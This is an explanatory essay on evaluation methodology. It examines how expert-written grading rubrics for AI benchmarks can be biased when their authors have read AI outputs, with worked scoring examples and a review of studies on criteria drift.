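# Bias in evaluation rubrics when expert authors see the AI outputs to be graded

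## How rubrics are written and where AI output can reach the author

In AI evaluation, a rubric is a list of criteria that a judge uses to grade an answer to one task. Benchmark builders use rubrics when a task has no single right answer, such as writing a legal memo, a treatment plan or a research report. An answer key is enough for a multiple-choice question, and a program can test whether code runs, but two good legal memos may have hardly a sentence in common. A rubric splits the judgement into short statements that a judge can check separately. If a reader gave each memo only an overall mark, nobody could tell what earned it or whether another reader would value the same things. Rubrics come from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues explain in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for large language models (LLMs).

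For professional tasks, an expert in the field usually decides which statements go in the rubric. If the expert has read answers from the AI systems under test, the rubric may reflect whatever happened to be in those answers.

Each statement on the list is a criterion, and a judge normally marks it met or not met. Most rubrics also give each criterion a numerical weight for how much it matters. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which covers legal and financial questions, experts chose whole-number weights from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Negative weights are for faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Many authors begin with a reference answer, a solution that serves as the standard of comparison or as the source of the criteria.

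### From criteria to a score

The usual score adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. In an invented example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit that a landlord refuses to return.

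| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the legal deadline for returning a deposit | +8 | met | not met |
| Explains that ordinary wear is not damage | +6 | met | met |
| Recommends a written demand before going to court | +4 | not met | met |
| Mentions photographs of the flat's condition | +2 | not met | met |
| Tells the tenant to re-enter the flat without permission | −5 | not met | met |

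The positive weights sum to 20. Answer A earns 14 points and scores 0.70. Answer B meets more criteria, but the penalty reduces its 12 points to 7, so it scores 0.35. An answer that met only the last criterion would score −0.25. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, raises each negative answer score to zero. Akyürek and colleagues average over all tasks before raising a negative result to zero, so one harmful answer can lower a model's mean. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks, uses a simpler formula. Its weights run from 0 to 1 without penalties, and the score is the share of the total weight that an answer earns.

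If Answer A also pointed the tenant to a free mediation service, its score would not rise, because no criterion mentions one. The score measures only what the author chose to write criteria for.

### Who writes and who judges

In PRBench, 182 lawyers and finance professionals produced 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. An LLM judges the responses, because having people check that many criteria for 20 models would have been too expensive. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, after a trial on 101 tasks in which it agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.603 against 0.589). Some studies keep human judges. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) had clinicians write five hard clinical cases and had experts make the final decision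 on all 552 verdicts.

Expert time is expensive, which partly explains why builders use AI to help write rubrics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) spent about $154,000 on annotating 872 Chinese legal questions for their benchmark, *LexRubric*. Wang and colleagues put more than 4,500 hours of human work into 4,014 criteria and the tasks they belong to.

Experts often write rubrics without LLM assistance. The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues tabulates 28 benchmarks, a selection it describes as representative. By a count of the table, experts wrote the rubrics without LLM assistance in 14 benchmarks, people and models shared the work in 11, and models did it alone in 3. The survey's text says that every professional benchmark relies only on experts, but the table marks three of the ten professional benchmarks as shared work.

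The "expert" label is broad. It covers PRBench, where many authors had chatted with a model before writing criteria, and LexRubric, where experts approved rubrics that an AI tool had repaired. The label shows who was responsible for the text but not what they had read.

### Where contact happens, stage by stage

Exposure means any contact the rubric author has with AI output on the task before the rubric is final. An author writes a blind rubric from the task alone, and writes or revises an exposed rubric after such contact. Exposure does not by itself show that the criteria are biased.

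Experts can see AI output while writing the task, before any rubric exists, if the graded turn follows earlier chat turns. About 30% of PRBench conversations have more than one turn. In these, the expert wrote the user's messages, and one of three models (GPT OSS 20B, Mistral Medium or DeepSeek R1) wrote the earlier replies. The expert had therefore read a model's layout, vocabulary and assumptions on the matter before writing criteria for the final answer. Mistral Medium is also one of the models that Akyürek and colleagues graded. The design has a sensible purpose, since people do ask follow-up questions, which require an earlier reply.

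Another route is *choosing tasks because certain models fail them*, which benchmark builders do to keep a test hard. Ismail and colleagues kept a clinical case only if GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together averaged below 0.60 on its rubric. The criteria came from answers that clinicians had drafted, so they contained no model's wording, but the models' output determined which rubrics were kept. *Xpertbench* (2026), ByteDance Seed's benchmark of professional tasks, applied a similar filter earlier. Experts were told to design tasks with low estimated pass rates, and a panel then kept the prompts that were hard for current models. An obvious way to estimate a pass rate is to try the task on a model, so the expert may also have read an AI answer.

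*RubricBench* (2026), a set of human-written rubrics for comparing with machine-written ones, uses a strict blind procedure for drafting. Its annotators worked from the instruction alone, without knowing the candidate responses, and its rules exclude any criterion that depends on features of a particular response. Annotators could still include requirements that the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

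An author who can see a sample response works from the answer as well as the task. Some builders choose this deliberately. Chen, Han and colleagues describe "behavior-grounded" rubrics, which people or programs derive from observed outputs, for instance by comparing a preferred response with a rejected one. They count three benchmarks of this kind, for research reports, spoken dialogue and the aesthetics of video. They explain the dialogue and video benchmarks by saying that some aspects of quality are hard to specify in advance, which is a serious argument for looking at outputs first. Staged unblinding is a compromise in which experts see AI material step by step, each time only after recording their own work. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), for example, annotators wrote at least three criteria before they saw a model's answer.

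Experts who edit an AI-drafted rubric see AI text even if they see none of the answers to be graded. For XpertBench, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from the prompt and the expert's reference answer, and experts developed the final criteria from that draft. Some experts will have changed the draft more than others. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which tests agents that search the medical literature, used AI at an earlier step. Claude drafted structured facts from the abstracts of published reviews (the direction and size of an effect, the certainty of the evidence, and the harms). Scripts then turned those facts into criteria and checked every number against the abstract. Physicians are now reviewing the criteria and marking each one keep, edit, delete or unsure.

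AI output can also reach an author through undeclared chatbot use, the only route that no builder designs. An expert working alone at home can paste the task into a chatbot and take criteria from the reply, and the published procedure will look the same. Chen, Han and colleagues report that the rules of *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark spanning several professions, barred its 38 annotators from any LLM assistance. Such a rule is evidence that the builders took the possibility seriously, but not of how often people break it.

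A second expert usually reviews the draft rubric. In PRBench, an independent expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, which is good evidence that they are accurate and relevant but doesn't show where they came from. AI output can also reach the author during review. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), an LLM flagged criteria that looked compound or ambiguous, and an expert decided whether to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each one. Rubrics typically went through two or three such rounds. The LLM commented on the expert's wording without answering the task, so this is a variant of the AI-drafted route in which the human text comes first.

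Authors may revise a rubric after seeing how models score on it. Chen, Li and colleagues ran three Qwen3 models of very different sizes on each LexRubric question, expecting the larger ones to do better. They flagged a question when the scores clearly broke that order or failed to separate weak responses from strong ones. An AI-assisted workflow then found and repaired defects such as vague or overbroad criteria, and legal experts confirmed the changes. The research team dropped questions that still separated the models poorly. The workflow is meant to distinguish a faulty rubric from a model's mistake, but the procedure relies on the assumption that larger models should score higher, and other Qwen models are among the 18 systems in the final comparison. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version for LifeSearch, checking low-scoring tasks for flaws and tightening those that were too easy.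 *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates the cycle with a program that refines criteria partly according to how many example responses meet each one.

Revision of this kind can also correct real mistakes. Gumus set a six-point penalty for citing a paper that the agent had invented or never retrieved. Ten answers cited an identifier that the agent had not retrieved, but in eight of them the agent had mistyped the number of a paper it had found. Gumus has postponed the question of whether a typo should lose as many points as an invented paper until the next version of the rubric. Probably nobody would have thought to ask this without reading outputs.

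At some point the builder freezes the rubric's text so that every system is graded on the same criteria. Gumus plans to do this once physicians have confirmed the wording, and to record every decision in a change log. AI output that the author reads after freezing cannot affect that version, though it can shape the next one. Freezing also does not remove any influence from output the author read while drafting.

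### Contamination and self-preference are different problems

Exposure differs from the better-known problem of training-data contamination, in which test items or their answers enter a model's training text and the model can then recall them. In exposure, information passes the other way, from a model's output to the rubric's author. Benchmark builders guard against contamination with recent material, private test sets, and canary strings, which are unique markers that help show later whether a file has ended up in training data. None of these measures keeps AI output away from an author. For example, Akyürek and colleagues hold back a private set of PRBench tasks to watch for contamination, but the rubric for such a task would still be exposed if its expert had built the task in conversation with a model.

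Judge self-preference is the tendency of a model that grades answers to favour its own text, or text from its own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on criteria that a program can check, so the correct verdicts were known. When an answer to a set of coding problems failed a criterion, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the answer was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. The ratio was far smaller for most judges. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written criteria, the bias moved models' scores by up to 10 points.

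Judge biases such as self-preference produce wrong verdicts on a fixed list of criteria. An author's exposure to AI output can affect the list itself, and so can change a score even when every verdict is correct. XpertBench uses "self-enhancement bias" for a judge that rewards its own style when the criteria are AI-generated, which combines a fault of the judge with a fault of the rubric. The two are separate in EvidenceAgentBench, where the main judge is a Gemma model and none of the four agents it grades belongs to that family, but Claude drafted the facts behind the criteria. Claude was not among the agents either, so this exposure does not obviously favor any of them. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of several judges reduces self-preference without removing it. Neither a panel nor a human judge corrects for exposure, because they grade against the same list.

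## How seeing an answer changes the score: a worked model

Simple arithmetic can show what a changed list of criteria does to a score. Suppose every verdict is correct and the answers stay the same. Write $s(x,R)$ for the score of system $x$ on rubric $R$, with $R_0$ for the blind rubric and $R_1$ for the exposed one. The exposure effect for a system is the difference between its two scores on the same tasks:

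$$E_x = s(x,R_1) - s(x,R_0)$$

Let A be a system whose answer the author saw, and B a system whose answer the author did not see. The differential exposure effect is

$$D = E_A - E_B = [s(A,R_1)-s(B,R_1)] - [s(A,R_0)-s(B,R_0)]$$

The right-hand side shows that $D$ is the change in A's lead over B.

### Four revisions of the same rubric

An expert writes ten equally weighted criteria for an invented task. Systems A and B each meet six, so they tie at 60%. The expert then reads A's answer, but not B's, and revises the rubric.

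In case 1, the expert copies three points from A's answer that they had not thought of and adds each to the rubric as a criterion. A meets all three, and B happens to meet one. A now has 9 of 13 (69.2%) and B has 7 of 13 (53.8%).

In case 2, the expert uses the three new criteria to correct what A got wrong or left out. A meets none of them and B meets two, so A's score drops to 6 of 13 (46.2%) and B's rises to 8 of 13 (61.5%).

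In Case 3, the expert loosens one of the original ten criteria and adds no new ones. The criterion requires the answer to list all the deadlines in a contract. B listed them all and A listed most of them. After seeing A's answer, the expert finds "all" pedantic and relaxes it to "most". A's score rises to 70%, while B's stays at 60%, with no extra credit for its more complete list. This is a form of criteria drift, in which evaluators change their criteria as they read more outputs. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) credits Shankar and colleagues with documenting it in annotation tasks.

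In Case 4, the two systems share habits, such as opening with a summary, defining their terms and closing with next steps. The expert sees these habits in A's answer and adds three criteria that reward them, which B also meets. Both systems score 69.2% and the ranking does not change. But a sound human answer that meets the original six criteria and has none of these habits falls from 60% to 46.2%.

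| Revision | A | B | $E_A$ (points) | $E_B$ (points) | $D$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (blind rubric) | 60.0% | 60.0% | – | – | – |
| 1. Copying | 69.2% | 53.8% | +9.2 | −6.2 | +15.4 |
| 2. Correcting | 46.2% | 61.5% | −13.8 | +1.5 | −15.4 |
| 3. Relaxing | 70.0% | 60.0% | +10.0 | 0 | +10.0 |
| 4. Shared habits | 69.2% | 69.2% | +9.2 | +9.2 | 0 |

In case 1, B meets one of the new criteria and still loses 6.2 points. To see why, let $u$ be the new criteria's share of the total weight after the revision, $p_x$ the system's old score, and $q_x$ the share of the new weight that it earns. The new score is $(1-u)p_x + uq_x$, so

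$$E_x = u(q_x - p_x)$$

A system's score rises only if it earns a larger share of the new weight than it did of the old. B earned a third of the new weight, compared with 60% of the old, so its score fell. By the same formula, the effect is smaller in longer rubrics. If the expert had added the same three criteria to a rubric of fifty criteria on which the systems were also tied, $D$ in case 1 would have been 3.8 points.

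Even shared criteria change the gap between systems that started with different scores. If A had met eight of the original ten criteria and B six, the three additions in case 4 would have cut A's lead from 20 points to 15.4.

### Why the direction is hard to predict

Exposure can help or hurt the system whose answer the author saw. Cases 1 and 2 have the same number of additions but opposite results, and one author can easily copy from an answer on one task and correct an answer on the next. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one revised as in case 1 and the other as in case 2. A and B then both average 57.7%. They were also tied under the blind rubrics, so a builder who looked only at the averages would see almost no effect, although reading A's answer changed the gap by about 15 points on each task, in opposite directions.

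Counting the changes doesn't show which AI outputs they helped either, because it only measures how much the author added. *RubricBench* compares a rubric with a reference rubric by two measures. Recall is the share of the reference criteria that the other rubric also contains, and the "hallucination rate" is the share of the other rubric's criteria that match nothing in the reference. With the blind rubric as the reference, cases 1, 2 and 4 all have a recall of 100% and a hallucination rate of 23%.

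Dataset builders have seen something like case 2 when selecting whole test questions. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four language-understanding datasets and removed the questions that a chosen "adversary" model found easy. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with a strong adversary. Scores fell most for models built from the same base as the adversary, and the ranking of the others depended on which adversary was used. A test built around one system's failures can therefore be harder for every system and still be unfair to that one. These figures don't predict the size of an exposure effect, though, because removing easy questions is different from writing new criteria.

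### What a ranking of AI systems can hide

Case 4 is the hardest to notice, because $D$ is zero. It also looks realistic. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended queries, and measured similarity in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts. Responses from different models to the same query had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, while random pairs scored between 10% and 20%. Most responses to a request for a metaphor about time centered on the idea that time is a river.

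The figures may not apply to legal memos, because many of those queries were creative and a memo leaves less room for variety. Case 4 also depends on models resembling each other more than they resemble people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of legal judgments, cites work by Wenger and Kenett that comes closer to showing this. They found that model responses to standard creativity tests were more alike than human responses, even after controlling for structure.

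*Insider Knowledge* (2026) applies similar reasoning to systems that search documents and write reports. If a language model supplied the list of facts that a good report must contain, a competent system can reproduce or approximate the list. HealthBench may show signs of the same problem. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the benchmark's human-written answers do not score highly on its expert-written rubrics. Case 4 would produce this result, but so would hurried or very short answers, so the finding is only weak evidence for Case 4.

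Models share mistakes as well as habits. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two earlier studies which found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts. An expert who corrects A's mistakes may therefore be correcting B's too. If both systems fail all three new criteria in case 2, both scores fall to 46.2%, while a human answer that met six of the original ten criteria and all three new ones would score 69.2%. $D$ is again zero, but this time the hidden effect favors the human answer.

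Researchers who evaluate search engines ran into this problem two decades ago. At TREC, a yearly series of evaluations, assessors judge only the documents that participating systems rank near the top and count the rest as irrelevant. In *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) rescored each system without the relevant documents that only its own research group had contributed. One system's score on the standard measure fell from 0.266 to 0.202. They warned that this check will not detect the bias if all the contributing systems are very similar, because their documents overlap too much. Comparing A with B has the same weakness, and only an answer from outside the group can reveal what A and B share.

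### Omissions, weights and penalties

An author can also bias a rubric by omitting criteria. If two of the ten blind criteria concern a topic that B handles well and A never raises, an author who reads A before drafting may not think of the topic and may leave both out. On the remaining eight criteria, A scores 6 of 8 (75%) and B scores 4 of 8 (50%). The two omissions create a gap of 25 percentage points, compared with 15.4 for three copied criteria.

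Omissions are also harder to catch in review than copied criteria, because a second expert has nothing on the page to object to. In their survey, Chen, Han and colleagues describe a "criteria gap bias", in which a rubric that names what judges should attend to also permits them to ignore everything else.

Personnel psychologists have long worried about both kinds of error. They use "criterion" for a whole measure of job performance, while rubric authors use it for a single item in a rubric. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (National Research Council, 1991), a study of US military jobs, calls a measure contaminated if it includes things that are not part of the job, and deficient if it leaves out important parts. It cites the psychologist Lee Cronbach's concern that either fault can make one selection test look more valid and another less. Educational testing has a similar idea for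 case 1, which Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness". This occurs when something other than the skill being tested makes items easier for some candidates (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026).

Automatic revision can create omissions too. The program that Tkachenko and colleagues built removes a criterion if a weaker model meets it over 10 percentage points more often than a stronger one. If A is the stronger model in case 2, the program would remove the two corrections that B meets and keep the one that both fail, and the systems would tie again at 6 of 11. That is sensible if the two criteria were mistaken, but if A did make those errors, the rubric no longer penalizes them.

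An author can change the result by changing the weights, without adding or removing any text. Doubling a criterion's weight has the same arithmetic effect as writing it twice. Suppose A meets one of the original ten criteria that B misses, and the author doubles its weight because A handled the point impressively. A then scores 7 of 11 (63.6%) and B scores 6 of 11 (54.5%).

Negative criteria work differently because their weights are not included in the denominator. If the author adds a two-point penalty for an error that only A made, A falls from 60% to 40% and B stays at 60%. If the author instead adds a two-point reward for avoiding the error, A scores 6 of 12 (50%) and B scores 8 of 12 (66.7%), a gap of 16.7 percentage points instead of 20. The reward also raises the scores of all systems that avoided the error, while the penalty leaves those scores unchanged.

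A penalty for a mistake peculiar to one system is therefore an efficient way to lower that system's score, even if the author doesn't intend this. Fixing the severity scale beforehand is a partial remedy. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), a program assigns weights from −10 to 10 according to tiers of clinical severity. This limits how much annoyance at a particular answer can inflate a weight, but it doesn't limit which errors get a criterion.

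### When exposure does no harm

None of this makes the blind rubric correct. Its author may have forgotten something important. Personnel psychology has the notion of an "ultimate criterion", a complete standard that practical measures only approximate. If $R^*$ is the ideal rubric in that sense, then

$$s(x,R_1)-s(x,R^*) = [s(x,R_0)-s(x,R^*)] + E_x$$

A large differential effect does not prove bias, because the exposed rubric's error is the blind rubric's error plus the exposure effect, and the two can cancel out. If the thirteen criteria in case 2 are exactly the ideal rubric, the blind version overrated A by 13.8 points and reading A's answer removed the whole error. The new ranking is then right, even though $D$ is −15.4 points.

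There are practical reasons to expect that seeing responses helps somewhat. *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of machine-written rubrics, shows responses to its generators because criteria written from the query alone are often generic or unconnected to real outputs. It also combines rubrics from several models to avoid the "perspective bias" of a single model.

Exposure is harmless, and can be helpful, when an added criterion belongs in the ideal rubric and the author would have added it whichever system they had seen. An author would add the shared habits of case 4 after reading either system, but that doesn't make them part of a good answer. The corrections in case 2 may all be valid and still give the wrong ranking. Suppose the ideal rubric has three further criteria that A meets and B fails, which the author would have noticed on reading B. On all sixteen criteria, A scores 9 (56.3%) and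 B scores 8 (50%), but the exposed rubric lacks those three and puts B 15 percentage points ahead.

The "whichever system" requirement resembles a statistical point in *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) about researchers who run a single, reasonable analysis. The paper uses $T(y;\varphi)$ for a test whose details $\varphi$ the researcher fixed in advance, and $T(y;\varphi(y))$ for a test whose details depend on the data $y$. In the second case, the researcher has not searched for a good result, but would have run a different test on different data. Similarly, a rubric author who reads A may write one rubric in good faith, but would have written another after reading B.

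*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives an upper bound on the bias that such choices can cause. When an analyst looks at the data and then picks one of several statistics to report, the reported value differs from the true one, on average, by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$. Here $\sigma$ describes how much the statistics vary by chance, and $I$ measures how much the choice depends on their values. If the choice does not depend on the statistics' values, both $I$ and the bias are zero.

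Suppose a rubric author chooses between two criteria, and A's answers meet each one half the time, independently of the other. If the author chooses without reading A's answer, A passes 50% of the time. If the author reads the answer first and chooses a criterion it meets whenever there is one, A passes 75% of the time. This bias of 25 points is within the theorem's limit, which is about 42 points here. But the theorem covers only luck in a particular answer. If A always ends with a table, its next answer will have one too, so a criterion that rewards tables involves no error in the theorem's sense. Much of what an author might copy from an answer is a stable habit of this kind.

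Showing the author every system's answers is one way to meet the "whichever system" requirement. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, describes assessors who saw all the systems' answers to a question in a single list, so no system had the special position of A. The assessors used these answers and their own earlier searches to write down the facts that a response could contain, marked the vital ones, and only then graded each response. A system that arrives later does not have the same protection. Slides from the 2020 meeting of CLEF, a European evaluation forum, draw this distinction by calling a test collection "fair" if it has no bias against the systems used to build it, and "reusable" if it is also fair to others. Seeing every system also does not remove the influence of habits that all the systems share, although the assessors' own searches gave them some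 material from elsewhere.

The criterion "Uses proof by induction", from *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), is a hard test of the condition. It split four models' answers evenly, because two of them used direct computation. Suppose the task is to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. Answer A uses induction. Answer B adds the sum to itself in reverse order, which gives $n$ pairs that each add up to $2n$, and then halves the total. An author who has seen only A adds the induction criterion, and A leads by 7 of 11 to 6 of 11. If the task asks only for a proof, the criterion does not belong, and nobody would have written it after reading B. "The argument covers every $n$" would have been a better criterion and kept the tie.

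Now suppose the task comes from a lesson on induction, and the teacher wants a worked example of the method. The induction criterion then belongs in the ideal rubric, because the task's purpose implies it. An author who had read B's neat proof might have been content with it and never asked for induction. Deleting the criterion for that reason would be a mistake, because B's answer is less useful for the lesson. It would be better to ask what else the author would have noticed in B's answer. They might have wanted the proof to show where $n^2$ comes from. B's pairing shows this more directly than A's induction, and it may matter just as much to the lesson.

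## Studies of people writing criteria before and after reading outputs

The revisions in the worked model are invented, but two studies describe in detail how real people revised their criteria while reading AI outputs. In both, people added criteria they had not thought of earlier and changed others. Some researchers conclude that nobody can write good criteria without seeing outputs, while others suspect that people fit their criteria to whatever outputs they happen to see.

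### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers set up automatic checks on a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the developer's prompt, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with those marks.

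Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They checked how GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old, handled 100 tweets. The model had to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, excluding hashtags, and describe each entity in a sentence.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model did. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that contained an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. An output with two proper nouns out of three would then pass, as in the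 relaxing case of the worked model. The prompt doesn't establish which version is right, because it specified entities that a source like Wikipedia would cover and never mentioned proper nouns.

Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote just "Nike", and began to reconsider what the rule about hashtags should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. The outputs exposed an ambiguity in the instructions but did not resolve it. One participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, while another wanted the name without the symbol.

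Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but find their criteria by grading. Two participants chose to grade some outputs before choosing any criteria, and both were glad they had. One of them found rules that "aren't included in the prompt". A participant who had started with the criteria regretted it and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Sticking to the original criteria also had a drawback. One person twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was, only to be consistent with earlier grades.

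Shankar and colleagues argue that more time would probably not have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behavior, and new behavior would prompt new changes. They compare this to a court whose standards keep developing as cases arrive. The conference version of *Who Validates the Validators?* goes further and concludes that users cannot build evaluations independently of prompting a model and assessing its outputs. The study is weak support for that claim, because participants typically glanced through the table of 100 outputs before they opened the tool, and most then started from criteria that GPT-4 had suggested. Nobody wrote a rubric without seeing outputs, so there was none to compare with the rubrics written after seeing them.

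### Dietitians and mathematics teachers

In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) collected criteria from people who had not yet seen any outputs. They recruited five registered dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had used the services of a dietitian or a tutor. Each person worked on three questions. The nutrition questions asked whether a sweetened breakfast cereal suits someone managing their blood sugar, what to eat with Crohn's disease, and which diets to consider for losing weight. The mathematics questions asked for a hint on a half-solved equation, feedback on a wrong solution to a problem about two cars, and an explanation of the quadratic formula.

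For each question, participants first spent about ten minutes reading only the prompt, thinking about how they would like it answered, and writing criteria. They then read one answer each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, in random order. They noted what they liked, disliked or would change, and refined or added criteria. This second step took about 15 minutes. Five language models went through the same two steps. The researchers sorted all the criteria into themes and counted how many each group wrote in each step.

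The experts wrote many criteria from the prompt alone. Dietitians set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar, and worked out acceptable calorie deficits. Adding up the themes in the study's table gives an average of 22.4 criteria per dietitian before reading the answers and 25.6 afterwards, over the three questions. The teachers averaged 14.4 before and 17.4 after. This is evidence against the claim that people cannot build an evaluation without seeing outputs, though they may still need outputs to build a complete one.

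The following selection from the table gives the average number of criteria per person, or per model, on the nutrition questions.

| Theme | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after | Models, before | Models, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
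| Encouragement | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Dietary information | 5 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The dietitians' criteria changed most clearly on presentation. When they had seen only the prompt, none of them wrote criteria about formatting or whether the answer was understandable. After reading the answers, they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria each about formatting and 4.2 about understandability. The teachers' formatting criteria also rose, from none to an average of 1.8 each. These averages come from very few people. The five dietitians wrote seven formatting criteria and 21 understandability criteria in total, and one or two of them could have written most of these.

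The decreases are easier to misread because the "after" columns count only the criteria that people added or refined in the second phase. Dietitians wrote 2.6 criteria each about asking the user follow-up questions before they saw the answers, and 0.6 afterwards, but they may have kept all 13 of the earlier ones and written three more. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete answers may have narrowed people's attention. That could be true, but a dietitian who was satisfied with the first list would also have had little to add.

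The table does not separate new criteria from refined ones either, so it gives only an upper limit on how much the dietitians added to the rubric after reading the answers. If all 25.6 second-phase criteria were new and nobody dropped any old ones, the new ones would make up 53% of the average dietitian's final list. Any that only reworded earlier criteria would lower that share.

The lay users wrote 1.8 formatting criteria each before reading any answers, more than the dietitians wrote afterwards. This suggests that people don't always have to see an output to think of such criteria, and that a dietitian could have learned about the need for clear formatting by asking a client. It is also evidence against the idea that the dietitians merely copied the chatbots' layout, since the lay users asked for clear formatting without seeing a chatbot's example.

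The interview questions may explain part of the change. In the first phase, the researchers asked questions such as "What specific type of information should be included?", which invite criteria about content, whereas in the second, participants commented on what they liked and disliked, which invites criteria about presentation. Lay users heard the same opening question and still wrote about formatting, so the wording did not rule that topic out, but a dietitian may well take "information" to mean nutritional facts.

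### Criteria that correct and criteria that copy

Many of the second-phase criteria corrected the answers. After one answer described a product's sugar content vaguely, a dietitian added a rule to write "high" rather than "likely high" when the content exceeds 20% of the recommended daily value. Another dietitian added criteria against the paleo diet and carb cycling because a weight-loss answer had recommended both. A teacher who had read a long explanation of the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that determines how many real solutions there are, wrote that the answer should not describe what the discriminant does. A colleague who had read the same three answers wanted its implications included.

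Other criteria were based on features that people liked in the answers. After reading an answer that began by saying the product was a poor choice for the user, a dietitian asked for answers to state "right away" whether it was an ideal choice. Another dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods beneath the recommendations. A teacher who had read answers with an affirming tone added that an answer should affirm the student's correct thinking. Experts, lay users and models all wrote criteria of this kind in the second phase, and Szymanski and colleagues describe the three groups' criteria as converging on features present in the answers.

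The copied criteria in these examples may still be good. A student probably benefits from hearing which steps were right, and someone choosing a cereal in a store wants the verdict first. Requiring a bulleted list is more doubtful, because a short paragraph might serve a reader with Crohn's disease just as well.

In the second phase, the language models mostly wrote criteria that described the outputs they had been shown. They wrote none for missing or faulty content, whereas experts and lay users often did. A model added a criterion that the answer should explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian added one against using the term at all. On the algebra hint, a teacher wrote that the answer should stop after the first step, while a model wrote that it should break down the next steps. The models had very simple instructions and no special prompting, and they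 date from 2024, so newer ones might be more critical. Still, the contrast suggests that the effect of seeing outputs depends on the reader as well as on the outputs.

### Learning or overfitting?

The practical reason to read outputs first is that language models fail in ways nobody can list beforehand. In *Q: Should I practice eval-driven development?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) advise developers to "write evaluators for errors you discover, not errors you imagine", except for constraints they already know. The carb-cycling criterion fits this argument well, because a dietitian can hardly name every unsuitable diet in advance, and reading a bad recommendation is a quick way to find one the list has missed.

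Newer evidence also supports the idea that people learn criteria from cases. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, asked 12 people who use AI evaluators at work to improve a model's scores for items such as patient records, essays and résumés. Participants found their criteria gradually rather than starting with a full list, and one wondered whether the criteria would ever be exhaustive. However, they read records with scores attached, not answers written by the model. The study therefore supports the need for concrete cases, but those cases need not be AI answers. Rubric authors might learn as much from answers written by people, but none of these studies tested this. Shankar is also an author of all three works on this side of the argument, so they are not fully independent, although the two studies had different designs.

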